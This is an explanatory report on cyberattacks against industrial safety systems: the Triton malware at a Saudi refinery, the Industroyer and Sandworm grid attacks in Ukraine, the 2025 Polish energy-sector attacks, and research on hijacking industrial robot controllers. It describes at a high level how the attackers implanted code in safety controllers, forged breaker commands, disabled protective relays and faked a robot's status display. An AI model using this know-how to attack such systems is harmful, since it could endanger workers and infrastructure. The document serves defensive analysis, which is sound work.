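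At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Idaho National Laboratory counts six controllers, but both figures could be right, since one shutdown system may include several controllers.

The controllers appear to have shut the plant down because of a mismatch among their redundant processors. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the shutdown followed a failed check on the program code in those processors. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. Researchers at Cisco suspect that the intruders mishandled the controller, for instance by writing to the wrong part of its memory.

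CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), the most detailed technical analysis of the malware, reports that in tests, at least one main processor failed whenever the malware made more than one attempt to write its program to a controller. This may help explain the shutdown, but a single failure should not have stopped the plant, because a Tricon can continue with two processors. Perhaps more than one processor failed, or perhaps the controller treats a mismatch in program code more strictly than a disagreement about an output.

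Either way, the controllers' checks detected a fault caused by the malware, not the attack itself. A better-written version might have gone undetected.

The plant lost about ten days of operation. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown of the facility and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks far too low for a complete shutdown. E&E News gives the company's sales as more than $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day, so $938,000 is less than an hour's sales. Either most of the complex kept running or the estimate omits most of the loss. The laboratory's figure fits better with E&E News's account of a partial shutdown.

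### How investigators found the malware

After the August shutdown, engineers noticed unusual traffic between the office network and workstations that should have been isolated from it. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco. According to E&E News's sources, Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security specialist, led the team. He later described a plant in a "state of panic". At first nobody could rule out sabotage by an employee. The team then found the files that made up Triton, and began to worry that the intruders had left other malware that would activate if the intruders lost their connection.

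The intruders realised in mid-August that the investigators had spotted them, and deleted their tools from the engineering workstations. When the company changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders tried to keep their access by changing the phone numbers in its contact lists to capture the codes.

Petro Rabigh hired the American security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, to remove the attackers. But the attackers got back into the office network some weeks later and searched a file server for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown.

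Dragos found the malware independently in mid-November 2017 and alerted its customers and the US government. FireEye published the first public analysis on 14 December, without naming the plant. FireEye called the malware Triton, Dragos called it Trisis, and the US government called it HatMan.

The plant was probably Petro Rabigh, because Idaho National Laboratory names it in the title of a study for the US Department of Energy. Jeffries and colleagues, however, wrote in 2022 that nobody had confidently identified the victim, and some official documents still do not name it. The US indictment mentions only a foreign refinery, though Hart Energy reported that the British government had placed it in Saudi Arabia.

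### What the malware put in the controllers' memory

One part of Triton ran on a Windows computer and another ran inside the controller. The Windows part imitated Schneider Electric's programming software. The controllers required no password or other proof of identity from that software, so they accepted the imitation. Schneider Electric had not published the protocol that the software and controllers used to communicate, but CISA thinks the intruders could have worked it out from a similar, documented protocol and from traffic between the workstation and the controllers.

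The installation began like an ordinary change by an engineer. The Windows part of the malware added a small program to those already on the controller, while the controller kept running. This program tested whether the controller had a particular flaw. If it did, the program used the flaw to gain privileges normally reserved for the firmware, the controller's built-in software. It could then copy a small piece of hidden code, called an implant, into the memory that held the running firmware.

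A Tricon normally compares the running copy of its firmware with the permanent one and reports a fault if they differ. The malware disabled that comparison. An attacker could have done the same on the Saga crane controllers.

Finally, the malware changed how the controller handled one of its network commands, so that a special form of the command made the controller run the implant. The Windows part of the malware then replaced the program that had delivered the implant with one that did nothing, which removed the most obvious trace.

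The implant could read the controller's memory, change it and run new code. A full reset would erase it, but Cisco notes that operators rarely restart safety controllers. CISA fixed the known bugs in a copy of the implant and confirmed in the laboratory that an attacker could use it to run any code on a Tricon. The test doesn't show how reliably the original worked. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the first version of the government's analysis, had already warned that the malware's creators might have fixed the bugs themselves.

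### Did Triton exploit a flaw in the product?

Dragos and CISA disagree about whether Triton exploited a flaw in the controllers. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that Triton used no real vulnerability and depended on knowing how the controllers worked. CISA described a previously unknown flaw in certain versions of the Tricon firmware, and Schneider Electric's own investigation also found one.

CISA is right about the flaw. Dragos got it wrong because it had the Windows program but not two files that the program loaded onto the controller. CISA examined those files and found that one contained the code that exploited the flaw.

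Dragos was partly right, however, because the intruders could load a program onto the controller without exploiting a flaw. The programming protocol didn't authenticate users, and the controller's key was set to allow changes. The intruders needed the flaw to get from an ordinary program into the firmware, where the implant could keep working after somebody turned the key to block changes.

### The key switch

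The key switch was a strong defence because nobody could turn it remotely. It failed at Petro Rabigh because it had been left at "program", possibly so that engineers could load changes without walking to the controller. The switch could not identify who was making a change, so in that position it also allowed changes from an intruder using an engineer's workstation.

Permission to reprogram a Tricon lasted until somebody turned its key back to "run", whereas a wireless machine's permission to run expires when the heartbeat stops. Turning the key blocked new programs that arrived in the normal way, but not changes made through the implant once it was in place. CISA found that any device on the safety network could then use it, whatever the position of the key.

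Schneider Electric had advised owners to keep the controllers in locked cabinets and never to leave them in the "program" position. It also recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key was in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised removing the key and storing it securely, and the FBI recommended regular audits of the keys. These measures are cheap, and any of them might have stopped this attack.

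### Would signatures or separate networks have helped?

Newer Triconex controllers use digital certificates to check who is programming them. Dragos considered these controllers safe from this attack, but CISA called such signatures a stopgap at best. The certificates are stored on the programming workstation, so an intruder who controls the workstation can use them to sign malware.

CISA's objection is convincing in this case, because the intruders did control the workstation. It also applies to the list of approved network addresses that owners could set up on the older controllers, since the workstation's address would be on the list. Signatures still help against an intruder who has reached another computer on the network.

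Separating the networks would have protected the safety controllers better. Dragos describes a firewall that lets the control system read data from the safety controllers but blocks programming commands. The engineering workstation has to be on the safety controllers' side of the firewall, and engineers have to go to it in person. Dragos thinks this inconvenience is acceptable because safety programs change much less often than ordinary control programs. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets readings leave the safety network but blocks all incoming traffic.

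### Stops the intruders could have forged or suppressed

An attacker with access to the stop logic can forge a stop or suppress one. Suppose a vessel normally operates at 8 bar and the controller shuts off its supply at 10. Lowering the limit to 7 shuts down a healthy plant at once. Raising it to 20 has no visible effect at first, but the controller no longer protects the vessel between 10 and 20 bar.

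Dragos judged a needless shutdown to be the easier and more likely result of such an attack. An attacker doesn't need to know which limit to change, because any unexplained change in a safety system can make operators doubt the system and halt production until they find the cause. The intruders at Petro Rabigh apparently wanted to avoid attention but still caused two shutdowns.

An attacker who wants to cause an accident by suppressing a stop has to know which trip prevents the accident and whether anything else would too. A relief valve, for example, opens under pressure without instruction from the controller. Jeffries and colleagues recommend mechanical protection like this and relay circuits like the one for Siemens' motor, which are harder to attack over a network.

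Nathan Brubaker, an analyst at Mandiant, told Dark Reading that hackers could use their access to other control systems to cause an unsafe state and then let it continue (*US Treasury Sanctions Russian Institution Linked to Triton Malware*). This could realistically have happened at Petro Rabigh, because the intruders had also broken into the ordinary control system.

### What did the intruders want?

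The recovered files could be used to control a Tricon safety controller, but none of them changed a trip limit or disabled a particular shutdown, so the intruders' aim has to be inferred. Before anyone outside the investigation had seen all the files, Dragos assumed that the missing ones held new shutdown logic for the plant. CISA's analysis showed that they held a general-purpose implant and the code to install it.

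According to *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems*, FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. CISA thought it very likely that someone had also developed a component to disrupt the industrial process while Triton disabled the protection, but no such component has been found. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. Cisco says only that the final phase of the attack never took place and that its purpose remains unidentified.

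The intruders' behaviour suggests that they wanted to suppress stops, not only halt production. Halting production would not have required a hidden implant, and they had already done it in June. They still came back with an updated version, and after August they looked for records of the refinery's response.

It is much less clear that they had decided to cause an accident. A government might want such access only as an option for a future conflict, and American intelligence officials have described Russian intrusions into other infrastructure that way. Some observers told E&E News that Petro Rabigh might have been practice for attacks on other targets. The malware also included functions it did not need, for several other industrial protocols. CISA noted that these could have come from another project or from a tool for attacking other equipment.

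### Who was responsible?

Iran was an early suspect. It had a motive to attack Saudi industry, and investigators found signs that a hacking group linked to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. Russia seemed less likely at first because its relations with Saudi Arabia were improving.

In October 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM), a state institute in Moscow. Somebody had used an internet address registered to the institute to read public reports about Triton. One of the intruders' tools also contained a nickname that FireEye connected with a person there.

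FireEye had "high confidence" in the institute's involvement. It said it had no specific evidence of who had written Triton itself, but inferred that the institute probably had the expertise to write it. It could not rule out that employees had acted without their employer's approval, though it thought this less plausible.

The U.S. Treasury Department (2020) reached the same conclusion and sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020 for undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* quotes the department as saying the institute was "connected to the destructive Triton malware".

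In June 2021 a grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, on three charges. Conspiracy to damage an energy facility and attempting to do so each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud carries a maximum of five. The Justice Department made the charges public on 24 March 2022. The State Department offered $10 million for information about Gladkikh, according to E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz*. The charges are allegations, and the law presumes Gladkikh innocent.

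### Other targets and older controllers

Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. In April 2019 FireEye reported that the group behind Triton had broken into a second critical infrastructure facility, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*. Dark Reading says the group probed at least 20 American electric utilities for weaknesses that year. But CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) found no sign that these actors had intentionally disrupted any energy infrastructure in the United States.

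Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a version of the Tricon that it released in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and still vulnerable to a similar attack. Cisco says more than 15,000 sites have Triconex systems, but that figure includes models that never had the flaw. Each plant also uses its controllers differently, so an attacker who wanted to suppress a particular stop would have to study each target.

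## How did attackers open breakers in Ukraine's power grid?

Attackers opened breakers in Ukraine's power grid by issuing the same commands that its operators use every day. In 2015 and October 2022 they sent the commands through the power companies' control software, and in 2016 they used malware that generated them. The 2016 attackers also tried to disable the devices that protect the grid from faults, much as the Triton malware could have disabled a refinery's safety controllers.

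### One switch, two reasons to open it

A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt a large current. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* compares it to the breaker in a house, which cuts the path of the electricity when opened and restores it when closed. The grid's breakers are in substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage.

Operators in a control centre routinely open and close breakers remotely, for example to redirect power or to disconnect a line for repairs. They send commands to a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer that operates the breakers in a substation.

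A protective relay can open the same breaker without an operator. It measures the electricity in a line or transformer and trips the breaker if it detects a fault, such as a short circuit, that could melt the line or wreck the transformer. *Resetting Protection System Complexity* (Schweitzer and Whitehead, 2019) quotes a 1962 textbook on the difficulty of this job. A relay may monitor a circuit for years before a fault occurs, and must then respond instantly and correctly.

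Neither position of a breaker is always safe. Opening it protects equipment but may black out a hospital, while leaving it closed during a fault can destroy a transformer. Engineers therefore usually design relays so that a failed relay raises an alarm but leaves the breaker closed. In Siemens' motor circuit, by contrast, a dead safety relay stops the motor. An attacker who disables a grid relay can thus remove the protection without cutting power.

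Disconnecting relays from all networks would make them much harder to attack, but the American research laboratory PNNL warns that this could make the power system work less well. Relays that can't communicate rely on deliberate delays to ensure that only the breakers nearest a fault open, so some faults would last longer.

### The attack through the operators' screens

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies for up to six hours. According to Dragos, they used malware to get into the companies' office networks, moved from there to the control networks and studied how the companies ran the grid. They then used the companies' own control software to disconnect substations. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, describes operators watching the breakers open, unable to regain control. The attackers also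 flooded the companies' call centres with fake calls.

The attackers used malware to gain access and slow the repairs, but not to issue the commands that opened the breakers. Those commands came from authorized computers in the correct format, so the substations accepted them.

Staff restored the power by operating equipment manually, but the attackers had wiped computers and ruined the converters that connected the control network to older substation equipment. Some sites had to work without automated control for more than a year.

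### Commands from malware

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, malware opened every breaker at Pivnichna, a transmission substation outside Kyiv that belonged to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. OT Security Notes puts the lost power at about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption. The outage lasted just over an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

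The Slovak security company ESET named the malware Industroyer, and Dragos called it CrashOverride. ESET's analysis, *WIN32/INDUSTROYER* (Cherepanov, 2017), describes separate modules for four protocols that grid equipment uses to communicate. The protocols are decades old, and their designers did not consider security. In the form the malware used, they did not require proof of who had sent a command, so a device would obey any correctly formed command that reached it.

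One module ran on a computer connected to an RTU. It shut down the program that normally sent the commands, took over the connection and kept other programs from using it. It then tried to switch each breaker off, on and off again. Each command consisted of two messages, one to select a breaker and one to operate it. This helps prevent a single corrupted message from operating the wrong breaker, but the malware sent both messages. Another module could repeat its commands endlessly, so a breaker that an operator closed remotely might open again.

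Ukrenergo's staff could still operate the substation manually and restored power in about an hour, so Cherepanov was too pessimistic when he wrote that any intrusion into a network with these protocols should count as "game over".

The attackers needed little other malware. In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018) studied logs from the incident for Dragos and found that the attackers relied mainly on stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools. They once tried the same administrator password on more than 100 computers. A timer in the malware then started the attack, so nobody had to click on each breaker, as attackers had done in 2015.

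Automation could have made the 2016 attack much larger. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that the attackers tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. The attack therefore caused less disruption than the one a year earlier, despite its more advanced tools.

Another version of the malware, set for 20 December, combined two of the modules. Slowik suggests that the combination may have been meant to defeat interlocks, which prevent equipment from operating in a dangerous order. For example, some switches cannot open until a nearby breaker has opened, because opening them while current is flowing could create a dangerous arc. An interlock can block a harmful command even from a genuine operator, but an attacker who knows the correct order can open the breaker first and then the switch.

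### The attack on the relays

The attackers also had a tool to disable Siemens protective relays. It exploited a flaw that let anyone with network access to a relay put it into its software update mode. The relay then stopped working until someone restarted it by hand. Siemens had released a fix in 2015, but many power companies had not installed it.

The tool targeted four relays at the substation but reached none of them. Slowik found that it reversed the four numbers in each network address, so a message for 192.1.2.3 would have gone to 3.2.1.192. The addresses were built into the program, so the attackers couldn't correct the mistake during the attack by entering them backwards.

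In 2018 Slowik thought the tool was meant to slow the recovery by interfering with the operators' control of the substation. A year later he proposed a more alarming explanation. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) reports the sequence that Dragos reconstructed from network logs. The attackers opened the breakers, then disabled the substation's computers, and then attacked the relays.

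Dragos believes the attackers expected staff to rush to restore power by hand, without knowing that the protective relays were disabled. An overload could then have damaged a transformer or power line and endangered workers. On this reading, the attackers forged a stop to provoke a restart and tried to block the protective stops that would have made the restart safe.

The order of the attack supports this theory. Relays have little to protect in a substation without power, so disabling them after the blackout makes most sense if the attackers were planning for when the power returned. However, the order also fits Slowik's earlier explanation, because the relays help operators control the substation, and losing them would slow the recovery.

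The timing is another problem for the theory. Greenberg says the attackers disabled the computers an hour after the blackout began, but Slowik's earlier analysis gives two hours. Cherepanov found both delays, in different versions of the malware. If the delay was two hours, the power was already back when the attackers turned to the relays, so even a working tool would have come too late for the restart. This doesn't rule out the theory, since the 2015 outages had lasted up to six hours and the attackers may have expected another long one.

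Restoring power without relays would have caused damage only if there had also been a fault or an overload and any backup relays had failed. SecurityWeek quotes Dragos as saying that the outage might have lasted months if equipment had broken, but that the likely effect remains unclear because of the grid's other safeguards. In 2017, Dragos had expected such malware to cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days.

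The tool and the logs leave little doubt that the attackers tried to disable the relays. Dragos infers that they also planned to cause damage, calling this their "most-likely intention". That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they wanted to destroy equipment or just prolong the blackout.

### Genuine software, forged commands

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion, a simpler version of the malware, Industroyer2, appeared in Ukraine. It used only one of the original four protocols. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attack before it cut any power. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) note in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that Industroyer2 lacked the original's module for wiping computers and many of the other disruptive parts of the earlier attacks. They see this as part of a move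 towards tools quicker to prepare, probably because of the pace of the war.

By October 2022, attackers had reached a server that ran MicroSCADA, a program for controlling substations, and may have had access to it for up to three months. On 10 October they loaded a virtual disc that ran automatically. It apparently used one of MicroSCADA's own tools to carry out a prepared list of commands, so the attackers did not need malware that could produce grid commands. An unplanned power outage followed.

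Proska and colleagues could not recover the list but believe that it contained commands for the substations to open their breakers. MicroSCADA would have passed these commands on just as it passed on commands from an operator. The installed version was obsolete and by default allowed access to the programming interface that the attackers used. The manufacturer had disabled this interface by default in new versions since 2014.

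The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. The attackers may have had their tool ready about three weeks earlier and waited for the right moment, but Proska and colleagues lacked the evidence to link the outage to the strikes. They attribute the attack to Sandworm, a group that works for Russia's military intelligence service. Dragos also links the 2015 and 2016 attacks to Sandworm.

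### Broken controllers and relays in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. A month later, CERT Polska, a national team that handles cyber incidents, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) because their only purpose was destruction.

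The attackers targeted the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. They got in through devices that served as both firewalls and remote-access gateways. Anyone on the internet could reach the devices' login pages, and the accounts needed only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen login may have given the attackers access to many of them.

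The attackers then destroyed the RTUs' software. They logged in to units of one make with the default password and installed a damaged version of the built-in program, which made the units restart repeatedly. On another make, they deleted all the files. The grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

At two sites in Poland, the attackers also disabled protective relays, which the Industroyer tool had failed to do. They again used an account with a default password, this time to delete essential files, and the relays shut down and would not restart. The account would not have been active if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. CERT Polska does not report any equipment damage from the missing protection.

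Some of the RTUs could check the manufacturer's signature on new software, a defence that Saga's crane controllers lacked. But the feature was off by default, and nobody had turned it on. Turning it on might not have been enough, because a flaw in the feature let attackers bypass it.

CERT Polska concluded that the attackers could have interrupted generation at the farms, but that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had gone offline. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the malware before it could wipe the computers.

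A smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how attackers switched its industrial controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators got around the lock by restoring the controllers to their factory settings and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short and no customers lost heat or electricity, but the reset erased the controllers' logs.

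The plant was undergoing maintenance, and its managers first blamed a contractor's mistake, much as specialists had blamed the first Triton shutdown on a mechanical failure. The staff began to repair the damage at about 7:30 in the morning, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10.

The attackers had reached this heating plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that grid operators use to communicate with remote sites. Operators require such sites to send grid messages over a serial link, a simple direct connection that makes it harder for intruders to reach the operator's own network. The wind farm did so, but the router at the end of the serial link also had an ordinary network connection for administration, which the rules did not cover. The attackers used that connection to enter the mobile network, where they found a controller at the plant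 that still had its default password.

CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and methods largely matched those of a group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. American prosecutors have linked that group to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The group had spied on energy companies before, but nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to it.

### Would message authentication have stopped these attacks?

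A message authentication code shows that a message came from a machine with the right key, but not that an authorised person ordered it. In 2015 and October 2022, the control system itself sent the forged commands, so it would have added a correct code to each one.

| Attack | How the attackers acted | Would message authentication have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Used the operators' control software | No |
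| December 2016, breakers | Sent commands from malware inside the control network | In part |
| December 2016, relays | Exploited a software flaw | Probably not; Siemens' update would have |
| April 2022 | Sent commands from malware | In part |
| October 2022 | Ran commands through MicroSCADA | No |
| December 2025 | Mostly logged in with default or stolen passwords | No |

The original Industroyer is the hardest case to judge because its modules worked in different ways. One module could search the network for substation equipment and send commands to whatever it found. Authentication would have stopped this module on any computer that didn't hold the right key.

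The module that took over the connection to an RTU ran on a computer that would normally have held the key. Malware controlling that computer could probably have used the key for its own commands, as with the certificates on Triconex workstations. A third module changed settings on the server that relayed the operators' commands, and the server would have authenticated the resulting messages as its own.

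Authentication would still help, because attackers would have to take over one of the few computers with a key instead of any computer on the network. But it would not protect the grid from an attacker who has reached the control room's software. Proska and colleagues recommend requiring a login for MicroSCADA, separating it from the office network, and giving each user only the permissions they need.

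Requiring a second person's approval before one command, or a rapid series of them, opens every breaker in a substation would be a further safeguard. It could stop an attacker who controls only one operator's computer. However, operators sometimes have to disconnect large areas within seconds to save the rest of the grid, so the rule would need an emergency exception, which attackers could try to abuse.

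### Why authentication is still uncommon

Authenticated versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than 20 years, but few owners use them. CISA reached this conclusion in its February 2026 guidance, MeriTalk reported. The agency interviewed owners and operators to find out why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026).

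Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of interrupting operations among the reasons. That fear is reasonable, since an expired certificate or a missing key could keep an operator from opening a breaker in an emergency. Europe's railways avoid this problem by accepting emergency stops without a code. A power grid can't safely do the same, because a forged command to open a breaker can black out part of a city, while a forged stop may delay a train.

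A cheaper option is to keep the old equipment and put a gateway in front of it that authenticates messages from other parts of the network. Messages between the gateway and the equipment remain unprotected, so a gateway at the entrance to a substation would not block commands from malware on a computer inside.

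## Can software defeat a robot's emergency stop?

Software can defeat a robot's emergency stop if the stop signal passes through software on its way to the motors. In 2017, researchers from Politecnico di Milano and Trend Micro took over an industrial robot, but none of their attacks disabled its stop button, which had its own wiring. They could, however, make the robot's screen show that the motors were off when they were on, which might lead someone to walk up to an arm that was about to move.

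### Inside an industrial robot

An industrial robot is a mechanical arm with a motor at each joint and a tool, such as a gripper or a welder, at the end. A cabinet called the controller holds the robot's computers and power electronics. Operators program the arm or steer it manually with a teach pendant, which looks like a rugged tablet with a joystick and buttons.

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues used a small ABB arm that can carry 6 kilograms, with one of ABB's most common controllers. The installation cost about $75,000, including the cage around the arm. The controller's main computer runs the robot's program and plans its movements, and a second computer drives the motors. The main computer has ports for the factory network, a technician's laptop and USB sticks. Some owners also attach a "service box", a router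 that lets the manufacturer maintain the robot remotely.

A separate safety board consists mostly of relays and simple circuits that the user can't reprogram. Wires connect it to the emergency stop buttons, a key switch that selects automatic or manual mode, and a dead-man switch on the pendant. The arm runs a stored program unattended in automatic mode, but in manual mode it moves only while the operator holds down the dead-man switch. When somebody presses an emergency stop button, relays on the board stop the robot, and the signal doesn't have to pass through the main computer.

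### Taking over the controller

The team found several ways into the main computer over the network. Its software contained passwords that owners couldn't change, and the computer switched off its login checks while starting up. Badly written code let an attacker run any program without logging in. The controller also accepted new software without checking for a manufacturer's signature.

ABB had scrambled the file of users' passwords but stored the key at the beginning of the same file. The company told the team that this was by design, because the logins were meant to prevent users' mistakes rather than keep out attackers. A checksum also protects against accidental errors but not against attackers.

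The researchers combined these flaws to turn off the logins, upload their own programs and restart the controller. This gave them control of the main computer and the pendant. The other parts accepted whatever the main computer sent, so the researchers had little else to break into.

An attacker first has to reach the controller. Most robots are on a factory's internal network, but the team found 28 directly on the internet, at least one of which required no login. *Rogue Robots*, Trend Micro's report on the same research by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, also reports 83,673 industrial routers on the internet, about 6% of them without a login. According to the conference slides by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, *Breaking the Laws of Robotics*, the team didn't know which of these routers were connected to robots.

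### Effects on the arm

To measure how one attack affected the arm's movements, the team halved a setting that determines how strongly the first joint corrects its position, then commanded the arm to move in a straight line. The arm's tool strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres. Someone standing beside the robot would not have noticed, but an error that small can ruin a part or weaken a weld in a car body.

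An attacker can also change the robot's program, or feed false instructions to a program that accepts them from outside. Pogliani, Maggi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Insecure Code Patterns in Industrial Robot Programs*, found publicly available programs that moved the arm to coordinates received over the network without checking whether they were sensible. An attacker who could imitate the sender could therefore move the arm without breaking into the controller.

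Changing the calibration could do more damage. The controller corrects the readings from each joint for known measurement errors. False corrections make it misjudge where the arm is, so the arm may jerk in an unexpected direction when it next starts. Quarta and colleagues prepared calibration files meant to drive the joints past their physical limits, but didn't start the robot because that might have destroyed it. They showed the files to the technician who normally operated it, who confirmed that the effect would be destructive, though this is weaker evidence than the measured 2 millimetres.

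If the attacker changes the calibration while the arm is moving, a controller that monitors speed and position may detect the unexpected movement and stop the arm. The attacker can repeat this to keep the robot halted without sending a stop command.

### A screen that says "motors off"

In a test, the researchers altered the pendant's software so that its screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. A worker who relied on the screen might step up to the robot to clear a jam, and an attacker could then start a program that swung the arm. The wired stop button would still work, but the worker might not have time to press it.

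ABB objected that this could not injure anyone at a properly guarded robot. In a reply that Maggi and colleagues added to their report in May 2017, the company said that the display was for information only and not part of the safety system. Regulations require a guard around the robot's working space, and anyone who enters while the robot is in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the screen shows. The researchers answered that some owners don't follow the regulations, and that the installation used in the attack didn't comply.

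ABB is right about a robot with a working guard, because the guard's signal doesn't go through the pendant. But the false display is dangerous wherever an owner has removed or bypassed the guard. It is hard to say how common that is. In the team's survey of robot users, 60% had customised their safety measures, and about 30% found the standard ones too limiting for some uses. Only 20 people answered, though, and some of the customised measures were additional protection, such as sensors that track people.

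Operators can also check the mode switch. On the tested robot it was a physical key, so it would still have pointed to "automatic" while the screen showed "manual".

The study leaves this division between the software and the wired circuit:

| Safety function on the tested robot | Could an attacker change it through software? |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop buttons | No attack shown; wired to the safety board |
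| Dead-man switch | No attack shown; wired to the safety board |
| Position of the mode key | No; only the mode shown on the screen |
| Protective stop at the guard | No, according to ABB, if the owner has installed it properly |
| Speed limit in manual mode | Probably; part of the control settings |
| Timing of the brakes | Probably; part of the control settings |
| Software checks on speed and position | Yes, judging by the team's analysis of the code |
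| Mode and motor state on the screen | Yes, demonstrated |

Even a wired stop may briefly depend on software if it is a category 1 stop, which brakes the arm under power for about a second before cutting the power. An arm moving at 2 metres per second that slows evenly to a stop in one second travels 1 metre. If altered software kept it at full speed until the power went off, it would travel 2 metres, and more if the software sped it up. The team didn't report testing this, but the risk is a reason to have hardware check that the arm is slowing down and cut the power at once if it isn't.

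### Stops and switches in software

The wired circuit protects less on collaborative robots (cobots), which work beside people without a cage. On ABB's two-armed YuMi, the operator switches between manual and automatic mode on the pendant's screen, with no physical key. An attacker who controls the pendant could therefore change the real mode as well as the displayed one. Quarta and colleagues inferred this from the YuMi's software and had no YuMi to test.

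In 2017 another team, from the security company IOActive, broke into the software of a cobot made by Universal Robots and altered its safety settings. Fortune (2017) reported that they did so remotely and disabled key safety features, which could allow someone to program the arm to injure people nearby. A cobot has no cage to keep people away, so it has to limit its own speed and force. If those limits are software settings, an attacker who changes them removes the protection that justified leaving out the cage.

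Some manufacturers had also moved the emergency stop itself into software, for example as an on-screen button. Pressing it only sends a stop request to a program. An attacker who controls the program can ignore the request, hide the button, or stop the robot when nobody has pressed anything. A physical button has the same weakness if its signal passes through a program that an attacker can change.

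Wireless pendants, such as one from the Italian manufacturer Comau, send the stop by radio, so an attacker between the pendant and the controller might block or forge it. As with other wireless stops, a heartbeat signal helps only if the attacker can't forge that signal.

The team suggested countering false displays and software mode switches by requiring the operator to confirm any critical change of state in advance, on a switch wired directly to the controller. This is simple, costs little, and doesn't require the pendant's software to be secure.

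Later work supports relying on separate safety hardware. Trend Micro and the Politecnico found that an attacker could manipulate robots through ROS-Industrial, free software that works with the major manufacturers' machines. In one test, the tool fell off the end of the arm. But Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* says this could happen only if the owner had not configured the safety system properly. With a proper configuration, an attacker would struggle to cause damaging movements but could still cause small unintended ones and interrupt production.

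### Repairs and disputes

ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws that the team reported, and issued a security notice before the study came out. Some flaws were hard to remove completely because the controller relied on them to start up. Owners also had to install the updates, which many hesitate to do because an update halts production and may introduce new faults.

The Spanish security company Alias Robotics later examined the same model of arm and controller and found about 25 flaws, including default passwords printed in public manuals. Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > ABB > Irc5 Firmware* lists the severity of the password flaw as 9.8 out of 10. ABB called the passwords a documented feature that helped customers with installation. Alias Robotics praised ABB for responding promptly and explaining its decisions, but replied that it had found several production systems still using the default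 passwords and that the controller should force owners to choose new ones. Alias Robotics has the better argument, since a warning in a manual protects only those who act on it, and attackers used default passwords to wreck grid equipment in Poland in 2025.

Alias Robotics was much harsher about two other manufacturers. It accused Universal Robots of ignoring serious flaws that it had reported in 2019. It also published 14 flaws in wheeled robots from Mobile Industrial Robots, some of which work in hospitals and airports. Alias Robotics' *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* describes months of failed interactions with the manufacturer before publication. Alias Robotics sells security services to robot owners, so it benefits from their alarm, but publication may be the only way to warn them if a manufacturer doesn't answer. Universal Robots now invites such reports in its *Coordinated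 Disclosure* policy, last updated in August 2026.

New flaws continue to appear in ABB's controllers too. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-1913* (2024) describes one that let an attacker send a specially crafted message to stop a robot, make its controller inaccessible or run code on the controller. ABB fixed the flaw in newer software versions, and the record lists no known attacks.

### The 2025 safety standard

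Quarta and colleagues reviewed the safety standards for industrial robots in 2017 and found that none explicitly covered deliberate attacks. The main standard, ISO 10218, now does. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that the new edition took nearly eight years and was the first major revision since 2011.

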